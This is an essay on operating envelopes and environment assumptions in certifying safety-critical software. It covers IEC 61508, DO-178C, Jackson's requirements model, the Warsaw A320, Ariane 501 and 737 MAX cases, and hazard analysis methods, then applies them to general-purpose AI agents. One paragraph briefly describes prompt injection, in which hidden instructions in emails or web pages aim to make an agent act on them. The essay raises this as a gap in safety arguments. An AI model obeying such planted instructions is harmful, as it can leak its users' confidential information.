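# Bounded operating conditions as a precondition of safety-critical software assurance

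## What certification is and what an operating envelope is

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include the programs that move an airliner's control surfaces, shut down a nuclear reactor or keep two trains off the same stretch of track. In industries like these, a regulator must approve a system before it enters service, and certification is the process of getting that approval. A certificate covers only a stated use under stated conditions. Those conditions make up the operating envelope, within which the system's safety claims are supposed to hold.

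The developer has to supply assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will not cause specified harms more often than a stated bound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will cause certain harms very rarely or never. They want "rarely" quantified, for instance as no more than once in a million demands. Even a reliable system lacks assurance if nobody has produced those reasons.

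### From hazards to an assurance case

The order of work is roughly the same in every industry. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to functional safety (IEC, 2004) illustrates it with a small machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged solid cover. The operator lifts the cover to clean the blade. Whenever the cover is lifted, an interlock (a switch on the cover and the circuit behind it) cuts power to the motor and applies a brake.

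The work starts with hazards. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as thrust reversers deploying in flight or, here, a blade still turning when a hand is near it. Analysts have to consider parts that break, parts that do something unintended, and parts that each work as intended but cause a hazard together. For the blade, they might conclude that the brake must come on if the cover rises more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second. They also have to judge how severe an accident could be, from a bruise to an amputated hand, and how often the hazard could arise for the operator, who may lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

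The safety requirements follow from this, and the blade has two. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the system shall cut the power and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. This function shall have safety integrity level 2 on a scale of four. The first requirement describes a change in the world (the blade stops) and leaves open how the system brings it about. Bloomfield and Rushby credit this principle to the software engineer Michael Jackson.

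Removing one hazard can create others, so the process repeats. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the example of fire in an aircraft's cargo hold. Engineers can add an automatic system that detects and suppresses fires, but then they have to ask how that system might fail and what new hazards it introduces.

Next, engineers write specifications, which set out how the system will do its job and what each component does. For the blade, the components are the switch, the circuit, the contactors (heavy-duty relays), the motor and the brake. A good design keeps the safety-critical parts few and simple and isolates them from the rest. The engineers then build the system, and if they discover new hazards during the build, they revise the requirements.

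Verification follows, and Bloomfield and Rushby divide it into three tasks, after a scheme that its designers propose as a basis for certifying American civil aircraft:

- Intent: the specifications are correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- Correctness: the finished system is correct and complete with respect to the specifications.
- Innocuity: anything in the finished system that no requirement called for has no unacceptable effect. (A programmer who needs a few trigonometric functions typically installs the whole library.)

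In validation, developers ask whether a system that met its requirements perfectly would keep people safe in the place where it will run. Verification can in principle be perfectly accurate because it compares one thing that engineers wrote with another, but validation has no such guarantee because it compares a document with the world. Bloomfield and Rushby think that identifying the assumptions about the environment behind the requirements is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the whole effort.

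In an overview of its standard, IEC (2022) reports a study, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plants and in machinery. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of the incidents, in design and implementation in 15%, and in changes made after commissioning in 20%. Most of the incidents therefore did not come from incorrectly implementing a good specification. The sample is small, though, and "specification" presumably includes simple slips as well as false beliefs about the environment.

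The last step is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An assurance case about safety is also called a safety case. The argument is a tree with one claim at the top, for example that operators can clean this machine without unacceptable risk. The claims below would together establish the top one: that lifting the cover is the only way to reach the blade, that the switch closes before the gap reaches 5 mm, and that the brake stops the blade in time. Evidence, such as timing tests on the brake, is at the bottom.

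Not every regulator asks for this argument in writing. Rushby contrasts industries where the developer must write a safety case with those where the developer follows a standard and submits the evidence it requires. Aircraft software mostly falls under the standards approach. According to Rushby, the committee behind a standard has in effect worked out a generic safety case for a class of systems but has generally not recorded it. This works well as long as a new system resembles that class. If it doesn't, the developer may meet every requirement while a danger specific to the system gets too little scrutiny, and nobody notices because the argument that would have exposed the gap isn't written down. Written safety cases can also be flawed. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

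### Three standards and their integrity levels

DO-178C governs the software in airborne systems and equipment. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that such software complies with the airworthiness rules, according to its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). IEC 61508 governs electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems across industry, from emergency shutdown in chemical plants to railway signalling and machine interlocks. Other bodies derive standards for particular sectors from it. One of these, ISO 26262, governs the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, according to *ISO 26262 (Functional Safety for Road Vehicles)*, a glossary page by the software vendor itemis.

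All three have integrity levels. An integrity level specifies how reliably a safety function must work, and therefore how rigorously developers must develop it. Aircraft software has Levels A to E, assigned by how severe the consequences of a failure would be. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. Rushby counts the objectives developers had to meet under DO-178B, the predecessor of the current standard: 66 at Level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D. Cars have four levels, ASIL A to D, with D the strictest.

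In IEC 61508 the safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4, and each corresponds to a band of risk reduction. A SIL 1 function cuts the frequency of an accident by a factor of between 10 and 100, and each further level multiplies that by ten, so that SIL 4 reaches a factor of 100,000. IEC's 2022 overview has an example in which a machine without any safety function would kill someone about once in 10 years. A function with a risk reduction of 80 brings that down to about once in 800 years. (A caption beside the example puts the factor of 80 in the SIL 2 band, but by the overview's own bands it belongs to SIL 1.)

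A level applies to software as used in a particular system under particular conditions. IEC defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions "under all the stated conditions" for a stated period. Rushby notes that aviation authorities certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. If someone moved the interlock from the blade machine to one with a heavier blade that needs three seconds to stop, every component of the interlock would work as before, but the SIL 2 claim would no longer hold.

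### The vocabulary of limits

The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an American expert committee, starts its recommendations from the premise that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A useful claim of dependability must therefore state which properties the system will have and the assumptions made about its surroundings.

For the blade machine, the operating envelope would include the task (routine cleaning), the people who do it, the weight and speed of the blade, and ranges of temperature, supply voltage and electromagnetic interference. The last three are on the IEC's 2004 list of things that can cause dangerous failures. For automated vehicles, the envelope has its own document, the operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the conditions under which the system is designed to work, such as road types, speeds,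 weather and time of day.

An environment assumption is a statement about the world outside the software that developers take as true in the safety argument, such as "nobody can reach the blade without lifting the cover". If a cleaner pushes a brush, and then a finger, through a ventilation slot, that assumption is false, and the cleaner gets hurt even though the interlock works as specified. Another assumption is that nobody has sabotaged the switch. The 2004 guide puts precautions against unauthorised people damaging a safety system outside the scope of IEC 61508, so at that date a developer could comply with the standard while assuming that no such damage would occur. In a proof of safety, such assumptions are formal premises alongside the specification.

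The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations and inputs that a system encounters in use. Two identical blade machines have different profiles if one operator opens the cover ten times a shift and the other once a month. To estimate how often a system will fail, testers must draw their tests at random from its profile. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that just using the system "randomly" does not achieve this.

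A safe state is a harmless condition that a system can enter when something goes wrong. The machine is in a safe state when its power is off and its blade is at rest, and a train is in one when it has stopped. Someone then has to take the train out of service and the passengers arrive late, but Bloomfield and Rushby class the stop as a safe failure, in contrast to a crash. An aircraft in mid-flight has no safe state that is as easy to reach.

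That leaves the closed-world assumption, which needs more care because the phrase has two meanings. It comes from logic. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, started from the way people read a database. An airline's database lists its flights and the cities they connect. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, everyone concludes that the flight doesn't connect them. Ordinary logic does not license this step, since a missing entry proves nothing either way. Reiter turned the everyday reading into a rule. Let DB be the database and P(c) any simple positive statement, such as the one about flight 103. Whenever P(c) does not follow from DB, add its negation. The added statements form the set

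EDB = { not-P(c) : DB does not prove P(c) }

and one answers questions from DB and EDB together.

Reiter states explicitly that the rule presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the keeper of the database leaves out even one case because they are unsure about it, the rule treats that case as false rather than unknown. The rule can also produce contradictions. For example, if a database contains only the statement "P(a) or P(b)", neither half follows by itself, so the rule denies both, which contradicts the statement. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, a common type in which no statement contains a choice between positive alternatives.

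Engineers use the phrase more loosely, to mean the habit of treating whatever has not been listed as absent or impossible. The blade machine's hazard list has no entry for fingers in ventilation slots, and the design goes ahead as though that would not happen. This resembles Reiter's rule, but an airline's list of flights can be complete because the airline decides which flights it runs, whereas analysts don't decide which hazards exist. A gap in their list may mean that there is no hazard, or that they didn't think of it. Reiter's rule is also explicit, with theorems about when it is consistent, while the engineering habit is usually tacit, and how safe it is depends on how well people know the setting.

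### What rests on the envelope

Four parts of the case for a certified system depend on having an envelope:

- The premises of the safety argument: developers can write down and check what they assume about the environment only if they know which environment it is.
- The hazard list: analysts have some hope of finishing it when they know what the system will do, where, and with whom.
- The failure-rate estimate: a measured rate holds for the conditions that the testers sampled, so the envelope fixes what the number is about.
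- The runtime checks: engineers can add a guard, a simpler and separately assured component that checks or overrides a more complex one while it runs, only if they can say what counts as out of bounds.

People often judge how hard AI safety will be by looking at safety-critical software, which is an attractive reference class (a group of past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out). In 2011, Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He and Bloomfield have since listed the 737 MAX's flight-control software among system failures, in which parts that meet their requirements interact disastrously. They also place AI on the scale that engineers use for aircraft, with one failure in a billion hours as "strong" assurance and a stricter level for existential risks, but they call these allocations speculative.

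But the software behind that record had an operating envelope. General-purpose AI systems, which can perform many different tasks and are not built for one stated use, mostly go into open-ended deployment, where nobody fixes the tasks, users, tools and settings in advance. How much we can learn about AI safety from the record of certified software depends on how much of that record was due to the envelope.

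## Assumptions about the environment as premises of the safety argument

The safety argument for the blade machine works only if nobody can reach the blade without lifting the cover. Engineers can't find out whether that is true by testing the interlock, because it depends on the ventilation slots and on the people who clean the machine. In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how such facts enter the argument. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basic issues such as what it means to refine a requirement. They concluded that requirements are only about the environment.

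### Requirement, specification and world

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which is the programmed computer that developers are going to install, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will observe its effects. For a lift controller, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. The two meet at a few shared phenomena. The controller can switch the motor on and off, and it receives a signal from a sensor at each floor, but it has no direct contact with the lift car. Engineers therefore need three kinds of statement:

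- The requirement R is a condition in the environment that the customer wants: the car stops level with the floor that the passenger asked for.
- The specification S describes what the machine does, in terms of shared phenomena only: when the sensor at that floor comes on, switch the motor off.
- The environment assumptions W describe what holds in the world regardless of the machine: the sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops.

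The design is right if

W, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce what is on its right from what is on its left. (Jackson writes E instead of W, and other authors write D, for domain knowledge.) For the lift, the deduction is simple arithmetic. The motor stops when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, the car rises 8 inches more, and it comes to rest a quarter of an inch short.

Jackson points out that this is an entailment, not the implication "if W and S, then R". The implication might be true because of an unwritten fact about lifts, in which case it would itself be another assertion about the environment. In an entailment, R has to follow from W and S with no other knowledge of the world, so engineers have to put every fact they rely on into W. Van Lamsweerde's review of Jackson's work, *From Worlds to Machines*, adds that the premises must be consistent with each other,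 because anything can be deduced from inconsistent premises, including that the lift is safe.

Programmers must also be able to implement S without knowing anything about the environment. People who know lifts can then write R and W and derive S, and the programmers need only S. Testers or theorem provers check the finished program against S.

Now suppose the lift's brake wears down, so the car rises 12 inches after the motor stops. It comes to rest 3.75 inches above the floor and a passenger trips. The program still meets S. The deduction of R from W and S is still valid, because validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are true. But W is false, so nothing about the passenger's safety follows from the proof, and no examination of the software would reveal this.

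Some assumptions are more likely to fail than others. Van Lamsweerde separates laws of nature, which always hold, from hypotheses such as "nobody uses this handbrake below −50 °C" and from expectations about people, such as "the driver presses the accelerator when she wants to start". His main example is an electronic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, which the designers take as a sign that the driver wants to leave. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the brake could release by itself. Few handbrake designers would think to check for this. Van Lamsweerde recommends looking for circumstances that would make each assumption false.

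The terms used in W can also cause errors. Jackson asks engineers to write down, for each basic term, a rule for recognising the thing it refers to. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator responded only to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and Jackson thinks that an explicit rule for "shut" would have made this mistake harder to commit. He accepts that any such rule, like any general statement about the physical world, may have an unlimited number of exceptions. He asks only that it be good enough for the world in which the system will operate during its lifetime. A rule for "b is a bird" that is good enough for software in a children's zoo is not good enough for software that biologists use to study evolution. Engineers therefore have to know where the software will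 be used before they can judge whether a rule is good enough.

### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. Teachers of software engineering often use the accident to explain false assumptions, usually in a simplified form. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of course slides, take their version from Jackson. It concerns the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Since reversers that deploy in flight can cause a crash, the software has to keep them locked until the aircraft is on the ground. In the simplified version:

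- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- W1: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- W2: the wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- S: the software makes reverse thrust available if and only if it receives pulses.

By W2, pulses mean that the wheels are turning, and by W1, turning wheels mean that the aircraft is moving on the runway. Together with S, these assumptions imply R. But on a wet runway the tyres can slide on a film of water without turning, which is called aquaplaning. The aircraft is then moving on the runway, but the sensors send no pulses and reverse thrust stays locked. R fails because W1 is false, even though S and W2 hold.

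According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the A320's reversers deployed only once the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, regardless of wheel speed. This took at least 6,300 kg on each gear. The ground spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift and so put weight on the wheels) needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both gears. The wheel brakes followed a separate rule, based on a reference speed that the brake computer calculated. (The report's narrative of the flight also gives 72 knots for the brakes, which contradicts its description of the braking system.) The reverser logic therefore rested on the false assumption that an aircraft puts at least 6.3 tonnes on each main gear soon after landing.

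On that day the assumption didn't hold. Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed, as the manual advised. They also banked to the right to counteract a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left gear didn't register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers then began to deploy, and the wheel brakes started working about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres further on.

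Aquaplaning lengthened the stop. The *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, with notes by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, mention several millimetres of water on the runway and considerable wear on three of the four main tyres. But aquaplaning did not lock the reversers, so the classroom version is wrong about which premise failed, though it is right about the kind of fault.

It also leaves out the crew, whose decisions the investigators treated as the main cause. The pilots had switched off the weather radar, and they didn't act on a cockpit display that showed a tailwind above the aircraft's limit. They didn't work out whether the runway was long enough for their higher speed, and when the brakes failed to respond, they kept trying to brake instead of taking off again. The investigators also calculated that the aircraft needed more runway than there was at that speed and with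 standing water. So it might have overrun even if W had been true, although nine more seconds of braking would presumably have made the impact much less violent. The final report listed the braking logic as a contributory factor. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a page in Ladkin's collection, mentions a later analysis by Ladkin and Michael Höhl of the causal relations in the report. The analysis found fundamental factors that the investigators had described in their text but left out of their list of causes.

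A looser test would not obviously have been a better choice. If one compressed shock absorber had been enough to unlock the reversers, they would have deployed earlier at Warsaw. But a single faulty sensor could then have unlocked them in the air, so the safety argument would have needed a different assumption.

### Ariane 501 and MCAS

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. Its engineers had reused the inertial reference system, which calculates the rocket's position and attitude, from Ariane 4. The system's software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value never got near that limit on an Ariane 4 trajectory, so the engineers had left the conversion unprotected to save processing time. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The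 value overflowed, and the main unit and its backup, which ran the same software, both shut down. The flight computer then steered by diagnostic data as though it were flight data. The engineers had assumed that horizontal velocity would stay within the range of an Ariane 4 trajectory, which had been true for years until they moved the component to another rocket.

MCAS was a function in the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When a sensor indicated that the angle was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time and assumed that a high reading meant a high angle. That assumption was false on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian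 Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. On both flights the sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and all 346 people on board the two aircraft died. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a wrong stabiliser movement within seconds and cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. In van Lamsweerde's terms, this was an expectation about people. Boeing hadn't told pilots that MCAS existed before the first crash.

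### Where certified aircraft software fails

These three cases are famous, so they might be unrepresentative, but there is some broader evidence. Ladkin collected reports and analyses of computer-related (and "maybe-computer-related") aircraft accidents in a compendium at the University of Bielefeld. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, draws on it to argue that in most of the incidents the software met its requirements, but the requirements specified unsafe behavior in a circumstance that nobody had foreseen. Very few incidents seem to have come from software that departed from its requirements. Rushby's 2011 review goes further, attributing essentially all failures of flight software to improper requirements and none to programming errors. He suspects that the problems arise when software teams turn the requirements for an aircraft system into requirements for its software, even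 though DO-178B obliges them to show that the software requirements comply with the system requirements.

One of Rushby's examples is a Boeing 747 taking off from Johannesburg in 2009. Its slats, which give the wing extra lift at low speed, retracted because of false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched. He also cites an Airbus A330 that pitched suddenly off Western Australia in 2008, seriously injuring people on board. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, one faulty unit sent spikes of wrong data to the flight control computers, which led to false warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. As with MCAS, a signal no longer matched the state of the aircraft.

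The evidence is thin, though. Neither Rushby nor Daniels gives a count. Manufacturers don't publish their internal data, so outsiders learn of a fault only after it has caused an incident and somebody has reported on it. Certification also affects which faults remain. Under DO-178B, testers derive their tests from the requirements, which works well for catching code that departs from them but can't reveal that a requirement is wrong. Even if programmers made far more mistakes than the people who write requirements, the faults that got into service would still tend to be in the requirements.

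The code probably contains programming errors, although they have rarely led to incidents. Daniels cites a study in which Andy German analysed software for a Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and the less demanding Level B. Daniels also thinks that even Level A software is far from free of defects.

Rushby claimed that software error had never caused a crash in passenger service, and others have made similar claims. Daniels wrote in 2014 that, with over 22,000 certified jets in service, no accident that destroyed a passenger aircraft had been attributed to software failure. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, still hold that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was caused by a failure of software certified under DO-178.

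Warsaw was a passenger flight, and the fire destroyed the aircraft. Daniels uses the accident as an example of software that carried out an unsafe requirement, so his two statements are compatible only if "software failure" means that a program departs from its requirements. The aircraft dated from 1990, two years before DO-178B appeared, so the accident tells us little about that standard. The 737 MAX is a harder case because the FAA certified it in 2017, its software worked as specified, and the two crashes came well before Levy and Perl wrote. Their statement can be true only in the same narrow sense of "software failure".

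Engineers have long argued about the term "software bug". Ladkin records the view that it means a system design fault located in the software. On this view, it is often pointless to ask whether the hardware or the software was to blame, because engineers can often divide the same function between them in different ways. On what Ladkin calls the traditional view of systems, a specification failure belongs to the development stage, not to any component. Anyone who takes that view can blame the development of the MAX without faulting its software.

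The broad sense is the relevant one for predicting how safe a system will be in use, because false assumptions kill people just as coding errors do. The claim is probably true in the narrow sense, and it is evidence that the aircraft industry can build what it specifies. It is much weaker evidence that the industry can foresee the conditions in which its software will operate.

The aviation industry also has unusual advantages in getting W right. Rushby notes that passenger aircraft are all fundamentally alike, that big changes come 10 or 20 years apart, and that investigators look into every accident and incident. Engineers can therefore reuse roughly the same W for decades and correct it as they learn. Pilots catch some of the remaining problems. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 in 2005 and upset the aircraft, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries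 that the industry has relied less on automation than it supposed, and that crews are getting worse at coping when it fails.

### Writing W for a general-purpose agent

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools as well as answer questions. Suppose a company gives its staff a general-purpose agent that can read and send email, search the web, edit files and run code. A modest requirement is that the agent never discloses information to anyone who isn't entitled to it. To argue that the agent meets this requirement, engineers would have to write down W, the assumptions about the agent's environment.

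Engineers would start with the task. A lift controller has one task, but in one day this agent might summarise a contract, draft a reply to a journalist and copy a customer database to a contractor. Whether the contractor is entitled to the database depends on an agreement that the agent may never have seen. This is Jackson's problem with "bird" again. Engineers can write a usable rule for who is entitled to what within one task, such as sending payslips, but not across every task that an employee might think of.

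The user is just as hard to describe. The A320's designers could at least assume that trained pilots would fly it, and at Warsaw both pilots held captain's licences and had flown the A320 for more than 1,400 hours. The agent's user might be a lawyer who reads every draft, or a temporary worker who approves whatever appears on the screen. To meet expectations about people, Van Lamsweerde recommends writing procedures for them to follow. A company can do that for its own staff, though MCAS showed that such expectations can fail even with professionals. A developer who sells the same agent to the public has much less control over its users.

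The A320's designers knew exactly which shock absorbers the aircraft would have, but the agent's developer doesn't know which tools an employee will connect next month or how their vendors will change them. If a file-sharing service switches its default from private links to public ones, a previously harmless action discloses a document, even though the agent hasn't changed. Van Lamsweerde identifies this difficulty in systems built from online services, where foreign components appear, disappear and evolve outside the machine's control. He asks how engineers should bound the problem world in such cases and leaves the question open.

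Deliberate misuse adds to what engineers must consider about the environment. In an attack known as prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or a web page in the hope that the agent will carry them out. The assumption that nobody has planted misleading text is false for an agent that reads the open web. Van Lamsweerde notes that security requires engineers to include malicious parties in the environment they describe, and that it's unclear how far to go, for example whether the designers of a handbrake should plan for car thieves. Traditional safety engineering has often left out sabotage, as the IEC's 2004 guide did. The statistical method that Levy and Perl propose for certifying AI also leaves it out, since it covers errors that arise within the model, not outside attacks. This omission is tolerable for a thrust reverser, because few people can get at the sensors, but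 anyone who knows an employee's address can send the agent an email.

Finally, the agent changes its own environment. Jackson requires W to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in operation, and he warns that some systems change their environment, including traffic patterns and human habits, in ways that are very hard to predict. A lift hardly alters its building, but an agent might move a salary list into a shared folder for one job and, two days later, send out the contents of that folder for another. If the agent drafts good emails for three months, staff may come to trust the drafts and stop reading them before they press "send". The assumption that a person checks every message would then no longer hold, even if it was true at launch.

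Godfrey and colleagues write that when engineers can't show that W and S entail R, they can strengthen the domain knowledge, strengthen the specification, or weaken the requirement. Strengthening the domain knowledge means assuming more, which is easy on paper. In their example, a traffic light never shows green in both directions, so cars on crossing roads won't collide if the cars work properly and drivers obey the law. Assuming that users check every message and connect only safe tools would similarly complete the proof for the agent, but the assumption would be false.

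A stronger S requires fewer assumptions. For the traffic light, the slides suggest steel walls that pop up on red, so that it no longer matters whether drivers obey. The equivalent for the agent would be to block every email to an address outside the company. This needs very little W because the recipient's address is visible at the interface. But it also prevents much of the work the company wanted the agent to do, and confidential files could still leak through a public folder. Weakening R, for instance by tolerating one improper disclosure in a million messages, requires specifying which messages, and that again depends on the task and the user.

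Godfrey and colleagues remark that S is informal too for AI systems and other learned components. The lift's specification is a rule that a programmer can implement and a tester can check. A developer can instruct a language model not to disclose confidential information, but nobody knows how to verify that a trained network will follow that instruction. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after minor changes in wording. A tester therefore could not even establish that the agent meets S, which is the part of the argument that developers of certified aircraft software have done best.

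Engineers can still write W for a particular use of a general-purpose model. If the company restricts the agent to reading invoices from three suppliers and entering the amounts into a ledger, engineers can describe the task, the users and the tools. This restriction removes much of the original difficulty, but it also removes most of the agent's generality.

### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

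The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the same split. Among systems allowed on the market, its strictest rules apply to those it classes as "high-risk". According to Levy and Perl, these include systems for employment, law enforcement and the courts, and they need a conformity assessment, human oversight and extensive technical documentation before they go on sale.

These duties rest on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider must analyse the risks of both that use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For a program that ranks job applications, the intended purpose might outline W by specifying the kind of job, the language of the applications and that a recruiter makes the final decision.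 If an employer then uses the program on applications in another language, it is clear that the provider's analysis didn't cover that use.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different downstream systems. Such a model has no single intended purpose from which a risk analysis could start. Its provider must supply documentation that includes the tasks the model is meant to perform and an acceptable use policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and adversarially test them and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but the amount of computation used in training doesn't show where people will use a model or for what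 purpose.

The two sets of rules overlap when a company takes a general-purpose system that wasn't high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants. The Act then treats that company as the provider of a high-risk system. The company has to state the purpose and conditions of use and take responsibility for the risks, even though someone else trained the model. It may know little about the model's behavior beyond what it learns from the documentation and its own tests.

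## How hazards are listed, and when the list can be finished

A company that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for ranking job applicants has to work out what could go wrong with it. Someone can always think of one more mishap, so safety engineers list something finite, such as the parts of the machine, and look for hazards at each entry. Their main methods differ in what they list.

### Parts, flows, causes and commands

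In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers make a table of a system's parts, the ways each part can fail, and what each failure would cause. For instance, the blade machine's contactors can weld shut, so that the motor keeps its power when the cover opens. If each of the machine's five parts can fail in three ways, the table has 15 rows, and the engineers are done when they have filled in every row. The table doesn't include the accident with the finger in the ventilation slot, because no part fails in that accident.

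Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) examine what flows between the parts of a system. Chemical engineers developed the method for liquids and gases in pipes, and software engineers use it for signals. A team combines each flow with a fixed set of guidewords, such as "late" or "absent". For each combination, they ask what could cause it and what harm could follow.

With a fault tree, engineers start from the harm. They name one event, such as a hand touching a moving blade (H), and work back to its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". Let C stand for someone lifting the cover, S for a stuck switch, K for welded contactors, B for a worn brake, and O for a hand that gets in some other way. Then

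H = (C and (S or K or B)) or O

Suppose a cleaner lifts the cover 1,000 times a year and each of the three faults occurs on one lift in 100,000. The part in brackets then happens about 0.03 times a year, or once in 33 years. If someone also reaches through the slot once in ten years, the total is 0.13 accidents a year, or about one in eight years. If an engineer didn't think of O, the tree would still look complete, but the calculated accident rate would be more than four times too low. Fault trees also don't show engineers which events to start from.

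System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is meant to catch hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes how it works. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what and which feedback comes back. A controller in this diagram can be a person, a team or a program. For each command, the analysts then ask whether it could cause a hazard in any of four ways:

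- nobody gives the command;
- someone gives it, and the command itself does harm;
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, analysts look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe command. One common explanation is that the controller's model of the process it controls is wrong.

At Warsaw, the command was to deploy the thrust reversers. Under the first question, analysts would have noted that a missing command after touchdown could lead to an overrun. They would then have asked why the computer might treat an aircraft on the runway as still flying. STPA leads analysts to that question, but they would still have had to think of a landing in which one wheel touches down nine seconds before the other.

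There is some evidence that STPA finds hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby think that system failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, around the equipment and its immediate users. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a prescription-drug monitoring system and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and in both cases found previously unrecognised hazards in the social setting. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google judged that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although such judgments are easier to make in hindsight.

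### A worked count

Suppose the lift from the previous section has 12 signals, including those from the floor sensors and the door switch and the commands to the motor and brake. It has four operating modes: passenger service, maintenance, use by firefighters, and running on emergency power. The team uses seven guidewords: absent, unrequested, early, late, too high, too low and stuck. That gives

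12 signals × 7 guidewords × 4 modes = 336 cells

Some cells are empty, for example because an on/off signal can't be too high, but the team has to check each cell to find out which. Four of the filled cells might read as follows.

| Signal | Guideword | Mode | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor sensor | late | passenger service | the car stops above the floor and a passenger trips |
| Floor sensor | late | maintenance | a mechanic on the roof of the car comes too close to the top of the shaft |
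| Door closed | unrequested | passenger service | the car moves off with its doors open |
| Door closed | absent | firefighters' use | the car refuses to move and firefighters lose time |

The first two rows have the same deviation but different victims, so the team has to repeat the exercise for every mode. At ten minutes per cell, the review takes 56 hours.

After cell 336, the team has considered every guideword for every signal in every mode, but it can't be sure it has found every hazard, because the list is complete only relative to the signals, guidewords and modes it chose. If tenants wedge the doors open to move furniture, the lift has in effect a fifth mode, with 84 cells that nobody has reviewed. The team also considered only one deviation at a time. Reviewing two signals that go wrong together would mean 12,936 cells (66 pairs of signals × 49 pairs of guidewords × 4 modes) and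 more than a working year of meetings. The team may also have misjudged some of the cells it did review.

Relative completeness is still very useful when the chosen lists are complete. The lift's designers decide which signals exist and which modes the controller has, much as Reiter's airline decides which flights it runs, so they can search for hazards using lists they control. This doesn't work for the furniture movers, because the designers didn't choose that mode. But people use lifts in a limited number of ways, and after a century of lift accidents engineers know most of them.

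### The count without fixed functions

Suppose the office agent from the previous section has 12 connections to other software, and the team uses tasks in place of the lift's modes. Each task then adds 84 cells. If the company can name 50 tasks at launch, the team has 4,200 cells to review, which is feasible but would take 700 hours. The list is out of date the next week, when one employee uses the agent for a 51st task and another connects a 13th tool.

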